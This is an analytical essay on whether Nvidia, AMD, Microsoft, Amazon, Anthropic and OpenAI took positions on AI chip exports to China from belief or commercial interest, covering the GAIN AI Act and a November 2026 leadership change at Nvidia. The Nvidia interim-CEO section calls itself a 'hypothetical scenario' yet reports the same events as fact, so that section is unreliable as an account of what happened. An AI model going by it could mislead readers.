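Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by saying both that Chinese customers want Nvidia's chips because they are better and that those customers would manage just as well without them. Huang said that people without a better choice take the one they have. The two claims are compatible if the first is about the next few years and the second about the long run, but then his conclusion depends on how important the next few years are. When Patel spoke of "a few critical years", Huang asked which year he meant, then said that if those years were critical, it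 was all the more important for the world's AI to run on American hardware during them.

### Does dependence give the United States leverage?

Developers usually program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform. Huang argues that CUDA makes it hard for customers to leave, because software written for it works best on Nvidia's hardware and takes time and money to move. China produces more open AI models than any other country, and people in India, Africa and the Middle East will use them. If those models run best on Nvidia's chips, Huang thinks American technology will become the standard there too. He told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

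The best evidence against strong lock-in is that Anthropic, an Nvidia customer, also runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips. Patel also mentioned Tesla and Apple, which sold excellent products in China for years without preventing Chinese rivals from catching up. Huang said that drivers can change car brands overnight, but software developers cannot change chips that quickly. His argument is reasonable for smaller companies, which do not have Anthropic's engineers.

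The purpose of the leverage is less clear. If it means the power to pressure Beijing by threatening to cut off supplies, the United States can use it only through export controls, which Huang opposes. American officials may also weaken it by talking openly about dependence. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology. Chinese officials warned against the H20 within weeks, although Beijing had other reasons to do so.

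Huang himself mostly means influence over technical standards, and on this point the national and commercial arguments are hard to tell apart. In its annual report, Nvidia warns shareholders that demand for its products could fall if developers deploy open models on competitors' platforms. In the interview, Huang presented the same possibility as a loss for the nation, and he may well believe it would hurt both the company and the country.

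### Are AI chips like weapons?

Patel compared computing power to enriched uranium, which has peaceful uses but the United States does not ship to rivals. He also repeated Amodei's comparison of chip exports to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Huang called that "lunacy". He said the same logic could justify restricting memory chips, ordinary processors or electricity. He said countries should deal with dangerous uses by talking to one another and agreeing on what not to use AI for.

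He is right that the nuclear comparison is exaggerated. Most AI chips do commercial work, and they bring a country large benefits unrelated to war. A few thousand more chips also do not give anyone a new capability the way a bomb does.

But governments routinely restrict exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses, and Patel pointed out that the United States already restricts equipment for making advanced memory. According to Anthropic, Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Huang did not dispute this and said that finding bugs is what AI is supposed to do. When Patel asked how it could be good for China to find the vulnerabilities in American software first, even on Nvidia's chips, Huang agreed that it would not be and said, "So let's not let it happen."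 He did not explain how selling the chips would help prevent it. An agreement with Beijing would be hard to verify once Chinese developers had the capability.

Huang told Patel that the United States should have the best chips first and in the largest numbers, and that nobody was proposing to ship everything to China. Nvidia nevertheless opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority by law.

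### What Huang expects from AI

Huang's AI forecasts changed more than his policy position. In November 2023 he said that within five years AI would be fairly competitive with people on tests of human intelligence, and at Stanford in March 2024 he again said five years. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he thought AGI had already been achieved. But in May 2023 he had told the Financial Times that China would build its own chips if it could not buy American ones, and he told Patel the same thing three years later.

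The simplest version of the belief explanation is that the sooner leaders expect powerful AI, the stricter the controls they want. By that reasoning, Huang should have become more cautious, and the fact that he did not is evidence against it.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because Huang was talking about different things each time. Fridman had asked about an AI that could start and run a technology company worth a billion dollars. Huang thought one might manage it briefly with a popular product, but said there was no chance of such agents building another Nvidia. Someone can say that AGI has arrived in this sense without expecting anything like what Amodei calls powerful AI.

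In the Patel interview, Huang described AI as a very large industry. He expected AI agents to use more software tools rather than replace the companies that make them. He complained about "doomers" who had told people not to become radiologists, a profession now short of staff. He imagined thousands of other agents watching each powerful agent to keep it safe, and he said that Nvidia would be very large even if AI did not exist. These remarks suggest that he does not expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power between states.

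Patel put Nvidia's commitments to buy components at almost $100 billion, and the company had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs by August 2026. Spending on this scale is strong evidence that Huang expects demand for AI to keep growing quickly, but it would make sense whether or not he also expected superintelligence.

His more basic view, that AI is a powerful but manageable product, therefore seems to have stayed the same while his dates changed. That view could explain his position on China just as well as Nvidia's interests do. Altman and Amodei wrote about AI before they ran AI companies, but Huang led Nvidia from 1993 until he resigned in November 2026, so few of his statements predate his stake in selling chips.

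### Sincere, self-interested or both

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He thinks Huang does not expect transformative AI and sees Nvidia as an ordinary hardware business that is growing extraordinarily fast, so for Huang, winning means winning customers.

The most persuasive evidence for this is Nvidia's costly failure to invest early in Anthropic. Huang said in the interview that he had not understood how much computing power Anthropic would need, or that ordinary investors could not supply the funds. Google and Amazon did invest early, and Anthropic built its systems around their chips. A chip seller who privately expected transformative AI would have had strong reason to invest before they did. But this happened several years ago, and Huang told Patel that he would not repeat the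 mistake.

Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, offers the rival interpretation. He accepts that the United States might want other countries to rely on its technology, but thinks Huang refused to consider the immediate danger of arming an adversary because his "paycheck depends on not hearing the other side". One exchange fits this interpretation very well. When Patel asked Huang to set the benefits aside and say whether selling computing power to China had a potential downside, Huang described the downside of not selling.

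If Miessler's explanation is right, Huang could sincerely believe that AI is manageable. He would find this easier to believe because the alternative implies that Nvidia should give up a market. This is close to the motivated beliefs that Bénabou and Tirole describe.

Mowshowitz also allows that both readings could be true. He writes that Huang is promoting his company's interests and trying to mislead people into letting him sell, but he considers the harshest critics, who see only greed, slightly unfair. Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares, so he has no financial reason to attack its sales. He argues that Huang would be wrong even if AI remained an ordinary technology, because American customers need the same scarce chips, a point McGuire also made.

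That last argument makes it harder to explain Huang's position by his beliefs alone. Someone who cared about American leadership in AI and saw AI as a normal industry might still give priority to American developers and software companies, which badly need chips. Huang gives unusual weight to Nvidia's own layer of the industry. He asked Patel why one layer should lose an entire market to benefit another, and described the controls as serving "one company", apparently Anthropic. But the Brookings commentary reached a similar conclusion about exports from similar premises, and Brookings has no chips to sell. Someone without Nvidia's incentives could reasonably support Huang's policy, but those incentives help to explain why he argues for it so hard and concedes so little.

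### AMD's quieter campaign

Comparing Nvidia with AMD, its closest American competitor, gives some idea of how much the campaign depends on Huang personally. AMD, led by Lisa Su, also sells AI chips and designed one for China, the MI308. When the April 2025 licence requirement stopped sales of the MI308, AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on stock and orders.

Su took much the same position as Huang, but in milder terms, and she did not become the public face of opposition to the controls. In May 2025 she testified alongside Altman and Brad Smith at the Senate hearing. She accepted that controls matter for national security, but warned that if other countries could not get American technology, they would adopt someone else's. In December she said that AMD had licences to ship some MI308s to China and was prepared to pay the government its 15%. AMD sold about $390 million of them in the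 last quarter of 2025, several times what Nvidia made from the H20 under its own licences.

This roughly fits the interest explanation. Both leaders wanted to sell chips to China, but AMD had a smaller AI business there and so less reason to fight export controls. AMD also has no equivalent of CUDA's hold on Chinese developers to protect. As the challenger, it benefits when customers can switch easily, so Su had less reason to present lock-in as a national asset.

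Su and Huang talk about AI in much the same way, so comparing them can't rule out belief as the reason they agreed about exports. In November 2025 Su told investors that the market for data-centre chips would reach $1 trillion by 2030. Their agreement could come from their similar expectations for the industry or from their similar interests as chip sellers.

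## Nvidia under an interim chief executive, November 2026

In November 2026 an interim chief executive ran Nvidia in place of Huang for eleven days, and during that time the company said it had stopped shipping AI chips to China. This made it possible to compare two leaders of the same company, rather than only leaders of similar companies such as Nvidia and AMD.

In this hypothetical scenario, Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. The board makes Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive and begins looking for a permanent successor.

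On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. She said the company was "no longer shipping" them, but gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The same day, Nvidia announced a new board committee to oversee national security and export controls. Huang had offered to return, but the chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to reinstate him, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

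Six days later the board unanimously reinstated Huang, after President Trump pressed it to. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports that senior US officials had reassured the directors that his return posed no risk to national security. On 1 December Huang defended chip sales to China in written remarks to two House committees. The Korea Times quotes him as saying the United States cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China".

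### What each explanation predicts

If Nvidia sold chips to China mainly because of Huang's beliefs, sales should have been at risk when someone with different beliefs took over, and should have recovered when he returned. If the company's interests were the reason, sales should have continued under Kress, who took over the same business. The halt in sales therefore appears at first to support the explanation based on Huang's beliefs. Outlook India described the halt as a major change for a company that had spent years seeking more access to Chinese customers.

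This reading requires Kress to disagree with Huang about China or AI, and there is no sign that she did. She had worked with him for years and had warned investors about Chinese competitors in February. On the November call, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*, she said of Nvidia, "Our ambition will not change". If she shared his beliefs, the belief explanation also predicts that sales would continue. Neither explanation would then predict the halt, and its cause may lie outside the company.

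It is also unclear whether shipments stopped before or after Huang left, because Kress announced the halt without giving the date of the last shipment. If they stopped while he was still in charge, his departure cannot have caused the halt.

Nvidia's forecast does not help to date the halt. Kress said that the outlook for the next quarter included no licensed Hopper sales to China, but Nvidia was already leaving China out of its forecasts as a precaution under Huang. In August, it assumed no revenue from China for data-centre computing, yet it sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the quarter that the forecast covered.

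### Beijing was holding back the chips

According to The Standard, Reuters reported earlier in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips needed no further permission from Washington. The Trump administration had approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data cited in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

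The 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion at the $27,000 price reported in March. Nvidia's sales of Hopper chips to China over the previous two quarters were less than $3.3 billion, enough for about 120,000 H200s. If both numbers are roughly right, Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of most of the chips in Hong Kong. Whoever is in charge, a supplier with that much stock stuck at the border has little reason to send more.

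However, Beijing's restrictions are not a complete explanation. They had been in place for months, and Nvidia's sales to China had still nearly tripled from one quarter to the next. Something must have changed between late October and 17 November, and it is not clear that Beijing's policy did. Kress also did not blame the Chinese government, although Nvidia had done so in its August filing to the US securities regulator.

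China Money Network reports that some Chinese customers cancelled or delayed orders after Huang resigned, and they may have been reacting to his departure itself. If so, the change of leader would have affected orders, but more because of his reputation and contacts in China than his beliefs about AI. The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* describes his popularity there and his access to the US and Chinese governments.

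### The remote-access rule

BIS released its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, the day before Kress spoke. The rule responds to a pattern that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened controls on sales to China, and data centres in those four countries rented computing power to Chinese companies.

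The rule covers access through intermediaries as well as direct rentals above the threshold of about 760 H200s. It can also apply to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold. If a data centre will not give information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

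None of this required Nvidia to stop the shipments Kress was talking about, which already had licences. The rule also took effect only on 19 November, two days after her announcement. Kress mentioned the new controls on the call, but only to say that demand was far above supply and that she expected performance to remain strong.

The rule could still have made the H200 less attractive to Chinese buyers. Beijing wanted them to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, and a company that planned to put 10,000 in Malaysia would now be far over the threshold. It is unclear whether the existing H200 licences already allowed for that.

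Nvidia also had a legal reason to be careful. BIS now maintains that an October 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, although many companies had understood them to be legal. A supplier facing questions about its past sales to data centres in Southeast Asia might well pause everything connected with China while its lawyers worked out what the new position meant.

Despite the timing, Huang's resignation probably did not cause the rule. The rule came with a 132-page document, which BIS can hardly have written in four days, and lawyers had been expecting a similar rule. The scandal may have affected when BIS released it.

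### Selling to China became more costly

Political pressure on Nvidia increased sharply after Huang resigned. Investigators were already looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and former Nvidia customer, had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it acted lawfully, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Members of both parties demanded answers, and three export-control bills were before Congress. Shipping H200s to China was therefore a bigger political risk than it had been in October.

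It was also a risk for a small reward. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, and it forecast about $130 billion for the next, excluding the Chinese sales. Its shares had lost more than $1 trillion in value after Huang left. A board that cared only about profit could reasonably have given up the Chinese sales to calm Washington, especially with buyers elsewhere waiting for Nvidia's newer products.

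Interest can therefore also explain the halt, if the calculation changed in November. This is the main weakness of the episode as a test. Huang left because of a scandal rather than in a planned retirement, and the scandal also unsettled customers, frightened investors and led to hearings, so it is impossible to know what Kress would have done about China under normal conditions.

### After the return

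Nvidia's stated position reverted to Huang's as soon as he returned, but its halted shipments apparently did not resume then. The Korea Times' account of his December remarks describes the halt and mentions no resumption, and Nvidia had not announced one by the time he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

Huang's written testimony to that committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), does not mention the H200 or the halt. It says that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, that America should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than any other country, and that open models are important for innovation. Huang does not ask for sales to China, and he adds that "the U.S. government sets policy" and Nvidia's job is to comply. In remarks to the House two days earlier, he had argued that a complete ban would speed up China's own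 chip industry. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) describes the two statements as largely similar, so the omission is only weak evidence, but it suggests that Huang, too, adjusts how hard he argues for these sales to the audience and the political moment.

He also told the senators that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. This is surprising, because he had spent three years telling governments and journalists how export controls would affect the balance between the United States and China. He may have meant something narrower, since he then discussed how China and others might get restricted technology. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained in his statement that Nvidia had not sold restricted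 chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

The board's decision to bring Huang back is weak evidence of Nvidia's position on sales to China. HeadTopics reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Trump and Vice-President Vance intervened partly because they saw Huang as a protector of American open-weight models. Investors wanted the man who had built the company, and the shares rose 31.5% on the day he returned. The directors kept the new oversight committee, and Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. These changes could limit sales to China even if the chief executive favours such sales.

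### How much eleven days can show

The episode is weak evidence that Huang's beliefs, rather than the company's interests, had been sustaining the sales. The chance of Nvidia announcing a halt in those days might have been 50% if the belief explanation was right and still 40% if the interest explanation was, since Beijing and Congress gave any leader reasons to stop. These numbers are guesses, but their ratio of 1.25 would raise the probability of the belief explanation from 50% to about 56%. If shipments had already stopped before 12 November, the ratio would be close to 1 and the announcement would be almost no evidence about Huang.

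What Nvidia does next could be more informative, because the possible causes lead to different expectations:

| Main reason for the halt | What should happen under Huang |
|---|---|
| Huang's beliefs had kept the sales going | Shipments resume soon, even if the rules and the scrutiny stay the same |
| Beijing's import limits | Shipments resume when Beijing approves more purchases |
| The remote-access rule | Shipments depend on where Chinese buyers may use the chips |
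| Scrutiny in Washington | Shipments stay low while the investigations continue |

If the H200 returns to China as part of a new deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two presidents will have had more to do with it than Huang's beliefs. They were expected to meet again in December, and The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US* notes that the trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January.

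Licence applications would be better evidence than shipments, because Nvidia can apply without Beijing's approval. Mathur reports that Nvidia had earlier asked to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips and that the administration did not agree. If Kress withdrew or delayed any applications and Huang then revived them, that would be a fairly clear sign that the leader mattered.

AMD is another useful comparison because it also had licences to sell AI chips to China and faced the same remote-access rule, but kept its chief executive. If AMD's shipments stopped at about the same time, a shared cause such as Beijing or the new rule would be more likely. If they continued, the cause was probably specific to Nvidia, though it could have been the scandal rather than a difference between Kress and Huang.

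The most useful evidence would be a record of who decided to stop the shipments, when and why. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee, has demanded that Nvidia preserve its documents, and Senator Pete Ricketts wants to subpoena board members. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. His department handles the licences, so he should be able to tell the senators whether Nvidia's applications changed when the interim chief executive took over.

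## The GAIN AI Act, 2025

Nvidia's biggest customers also have a stake in where its chips go. In 2025, Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), which Nvidia was trying to stop. The bill would have let American buyers claim advanced AI chips before a company could sell them to China. Its sponsors tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

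### What the bill required

Six senators from both parties, led by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, introduced the U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on 6 November. It covered sales to companies located or headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip company applying for a licence to make such a sale would have had to certify that it:

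- had advertised the chips publicly, given American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them, and served those buyers first
- had no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one made in much the same way
- could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog, or cutting production capacity for American customers, within 12 months
- was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

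BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certification, and could still have refused one that included it.

The bill covered data-centre chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and less powerful chips if their performance density was high enough. It also covered any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, including the H20.

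The bill also removed a restriction on American cloud companies. A company that BIS designated a "trusted United States person" could move chips to any country not under an embargo without a licence for each shipment, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, it would have to meet security standards, pass annual audits and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. No more than 10 percent of the company could belong to owners based in embargoed countries.

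These terms were much looser than the Diffusion Rule's. Unless BIS added further limits when it wrote the regulations, an American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 500,000 of them in a single middle-tier country, instead of 70,000.

The exemption was not in the version that Banks and Warren submitted in September, printed in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). That version would have required a licence for exports to every country outside certain groups of US partners. By November, the sponsors had revised the bill so that it would reduce cloud companies' paperwork abroad instead of adding to it.

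### One order under the bill

Suppose a Chinese company wants to buy 10,000 H20s from Nvidia. Nvidia publishes a notice and waits three weeks. An American start-up asks for 2,000 of the chips and promptly takes steps to complete the purchase, so Nvidia has to fill that order first, leaving 8,000 for the Chinese company.

Nvidia then has to check its other orders. Suppose an American cloud company has a firm order for 500 H200s that Nvidia cannot deliver within the usual time. The H20 and H200 belong to the same generation, so BIS might well regard them as comparable. If it did, Nvidia could not certify that it had no backlog, and BIS would have to refuse the licence for all 8,000 chips in the Chinese order.

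Clearing its backlog would not have been enough if Nvidia could foresee another within a year. The bill counted a company's statements to investors as part of what the company knew, so Colette Kress's statement in August 2026 that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand would have made it hard for the company to certify anything. The bill would have worked much like a ban during a shortage, but when supply was plentiful it would have meant a few weeks' delay and some paperwork.

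### Was there a shortage?

In their September text, the sponsors said that demand for advanced chips far exceeded supply, that Americans were waiting months for them, and that chips made for embargoed countries used production capacity that could have served American buyers. Supporters wanted American orders filled before exports. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, told Congress that companies should serve American needs first and then consider exports that do not impair American access or help competitors.

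In *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, trade lawyer Thomas Howell replied that there was no chip shortage. He quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Howell called the bill protectionism because it would ration older chips that China could otherwise buy. He expected the licensing process to slow deliveries to American customers as well as foreign ones.

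Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) adds the argument that a Chinese company has less reason to negotiate seriously if it knows an American buyer may take the chips at the last minute, so it will offer less or go to a supplier outside the United States. Brookings also thought the wording was too vague, because a company might honestly fail to foresee a backlog that officials decide a year later was obvious.

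Part of the argument about prices depends on the version of the bill. Under the September text, sellers would have had to publish the price and quantity of each planned sale, which would have helped their competitors. The November Senate bill exempted sellers from disclosing customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. The House bill, also titled *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), contained no such exemption. Even under the Senate bill, Chinese buyers would have risked losing a deal late in negotiations.

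Two of the bill's supporters provided some of the best evidence against a shortage. Brookings quotes Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, telling investors on 30 October that "maybe the bottleneck is power", though he thought it might later move to chips. A day earlier, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had said that her company had been short of space or power rather than processors. (Amazon and Microsoft both give money to Brookings, which came out against the bill they supported.)

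If chips were plentiful, however, the bill would also have done less harm, because there would have been few backlogs and few American buyers would have claimed chips meant for China. The critics' remaining objections would have been about paperwork, uncertainty and lower prices. By August 2026 Nvidia itself was reporting a shortage, which strengthened the sponsors' argument after the bill had failed.

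### Why Congress dropped it

The Senate passed its defence bill, including the GAIN AI Act, on 9 October 2025. The House version had no equivalent, and negotiators left the act out of the final text in December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led the lobbying against the provision with support from the White House.

Banks raised the subject when Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee a year later. Huang had just said that American companies should get the most advanced chips first, and Banks asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight a bill with that purpose. Banks reminded Huang that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he did not recall the remark or know the details of the bill.

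Huang could favour serving American customers first as a company policy and still object to a law that blocks exports whenever an American customer is waiting. But Nvidia's lobbying is better evidence of what it wanted than his testimony, because he testified while the company was under investigation, which gave him a strong reason to agree with the senators.

### The companies for and against

The Wall Street Journal reported the main corporate positions on 13 November 2025, a week after the senators introduced the version with the exemption. According to BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*, Microsoft supported the bill publicly, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit had told Senate staff privately that they supported it too. Anthropic also supported it. According to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through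 new export restrictions*, Nvidia objected that the bill would interfere unnecessarily in the market. Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) adds that Google and Meta had taken no position.

The claim about Amazon is the least certain, because it relies on unnamed sources. It also conflicts with a letter that Amazon's trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI (2025), had sent to Congress on 8 September. The letter called the GAIN AI Act "overly broad" on behalf of 80 member companies. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists Amazon among the members. The Journal's report could still be right, since ITI said its letter was not the position of any one company, and Amazon may have come to support the bill once it included the exemption.

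For Microsoft, the belief and interest explanations predict different positions. Satya Nadella's scepticism about AGI gave the company little reason to support the bill, but its interests gave it two: priority for scarce chips and an exemption that would make it easier to build abroad. Hood's remark suggests that Microsoft did not urgently need priority in 2025, so the exemption was more likely the attraction. Brad Smith had been asking for something similar since February. InvestingLive (2025), a market news service, also reported that the bill's corporate supporters favoured the exemption.

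The interest explanation predicts Amazon's support for the same reasons. Jassy's beliefs are little help in predicting whether Amazon would support or oppose the bill. By talking to Senate staff in private, Amazon could also support the bill without publicly opposing a major supplier, although companies lobby in private for many reasons.

The bill's design also fits commercial interest better than fear of Chinese superintelligence, since a chip in a Chinese data centre is just as dangerous if no American company wanted it. Someone who feared a Chinese lead in AI would prefer a ban, but might reasonably support the bill as the strictest measure that could pass, particularly if they expected chips to remain scarce.

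That may describe Anthropic, but both explanations predict its support, which is therefore almost no help in choosing between them.

Google's silence is harder to explain. The company buys Nvidia's chips and rents out computing power, so it could have benefited from both the priority and the exemption. It also designs its own chips, but the Senate bill would not have required the certification for chips made only for internal use, and it would have restricted only sales to embargoed countries. Google may have cared less than Microsoft because its own chips make it less dependent on Nvidia, though Amazon also designs its own chips and reportedly supported the bill.

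Beliefs about AI do not explain the difference either. Demis Hassabis's forecast should have made Google more willing than Microsoft to restrict China, so Google's silence counts slightly against the belief explanation. But Hassabis does not set Google's export policy, and Google may have supported or opposed the bill in private without the Journal finding out. After all, Amazon was silent in public too. Meta also said nothing, despite Mark Zuckerberg's expectations of superintelligence.

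### Did the same companies back the 2026 bills?

If Microsoft and Amazon had mainly wanted to keep computing power from China, they should also have supported the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, three export bills that Congress considered in 2026. These bills targeted China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment but did not give American buyers a right of first refusal. The contrast with the GAIN AI Act is imperfect, because the AI OVERWATCH Act would allow some sales only if they did not harm American supply, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills.

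Microsoft's and Amazon's positions on the 2026 bills are not established. A November 2026 Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, says the bills could hurt Microsoft and OpenAI because both are trying to build data centres overseas. The AI OVERWATCH Act also has provisions to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in such data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon both have Chinese cloud customers. Microsoft and Amazon therefore have some self-interested reason to oppose the bills or stay quiet.

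ITI opposed all three. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that ITI asked Congress in September to remove them from the next defence bill, and that a spokesperson called this the "broad consensus position" of its members. Amazon was a member at the start of that year. The evidence that Microsoft was also a member is indirect. USITO (2026), which represents ITI and other American technology associations in China, lists Microsoft as a member, but a company can belong to USITO without belonging to ITI.

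| Company | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Export bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Public support | Not established |
| Amazon | Private support, according to unnamed sources | Not established; its trade association opposed them |
| Anthropic | Support | Public support for all three |
| OpenAI | Not established | Private support by November, according to unnamed sources |
| Google | No position in November | Not established; its trade association opposed them |
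| Meta | No position in November | Not established |
| Nvidia | Opposition | Lobbied against parts of them |

Membership of ITI is weak evidence of what a company wants. Amazon reportedly disagreed with the association in 2025, as did OpenAI, another member, in 2026. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* cites a Bloomberg report of 12 November that OpenAI privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. OpenAI argued in a policy paper that an American lead in chips would let developers pace frontier AI responsibly and give governments more time to improve oversight.

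That argument is about the dangers of advanced AI, and OpenAI stood to lose if the bills made it harder to build abroad. But tighter controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors, and the timing makes its support less informative. Politico had reported in October that OpenAI was lobbying less loudly for strict limits on chip sales. By 12 November the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, partly by campaigning against the AI industry, and the bills were more likely to pass. OpenAI may have become convinced that the controls were needed, or it may have decided to support bills it could no longer stop.

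## Anthropic's choices when its own money was at stake, 2025–2026

OpenAI supported the 2026 export bills late and in private, while Anthropic supported them publicly and left its trade association in September 2026 because the association was trying to stop them. Anthropic could be expected to support the bills whether it was acting on its beliefs or its commercial interests, so the decisions that lost it money or allies in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of its motives.

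### Amodei's argument for controls

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all people at almost all things would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that American companies would have that many chips. If China did too, both countries would have such AI, and he thought China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have it for a while, and that temporary lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI.

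DeepSeek had just released R1, a cheap model that did well on reasoning tasks, and many people took it as proof that chips mattered less than U.S. policymakers thought. Amodei disagreed. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, and said that companies spend the savings on training better models. He judged that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost this trend would predict.

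He also argued that controls can stop large quantities of chips even if small quantities get through. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth roughly $1 billion. Smugglers can hide that much trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson that month. It suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei denied that scarcity explained DeepSeek's innovations, since he guessed that it had a third to a half as many chips as the major American developers. This is a fair reply, but it also means the controls had not yet held DeepSeek back much, so DeepSeek's success is poor evidence about whether they can keep millions of chips out of China.

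A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei added an argument about safety. He doubts that rival states would agree to stop developing AI. But he argues that if autocracies could not get chips or chipmaking equipment for a few years, democracies could use the time to build powerful AI more carefully and still stay ahead. He expects the delay to last no more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips and equipment.

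He made the case more bluntly at the World Economic Forum in Davos the same month. Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* reports that he questioned whether selling American hardware abroad adds to American influence and compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thubron reports in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China is like* that he acknowledged the H200 was not Nvidia's latest product but called its sale a "big mistake" because it was better than anything China could otherwise get.

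In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. He thought a country three years behind in AI could be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing US Marines. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objects to this as the logic of rival blocs. That description is accurate but incomplete, because Amodei would also admit less democratic countries that met the coalition's standards and hopes the whole world would eventually join.

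A harder problem for him is that the lead he wants to protect may be small. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. In a policy paper about the world in 2028, Anthropic attributes China's progress to talented researchers, loopholes in the controls, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Tighter controls would close loopholes but wouldn't reduce China's supply of talented researchers.

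Amodei's position depends less on his forecast than the simplest version of the belief explanation would suggest. In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, he says he would oppose chip sales to China even if powerful AI were much further away, because China is set on building its own chips either way. His forecast also slipped by about a year between January 2025 and June 2026, but his position did not soften.

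He believed in rapid progress before he had a stake in Anthropic. He and several of its other founders documented scaling laws while they worked at OpenAI, and his team there published an estimate of algorithmic progress in 2020, the year before Anthropic was founded. OpenAI was also paying him to build AI, so he was never a disinterested observer. However, he wrote all three of his essays on chip exports after founding Anthropic.

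### The case that Anthropic is protecting its business

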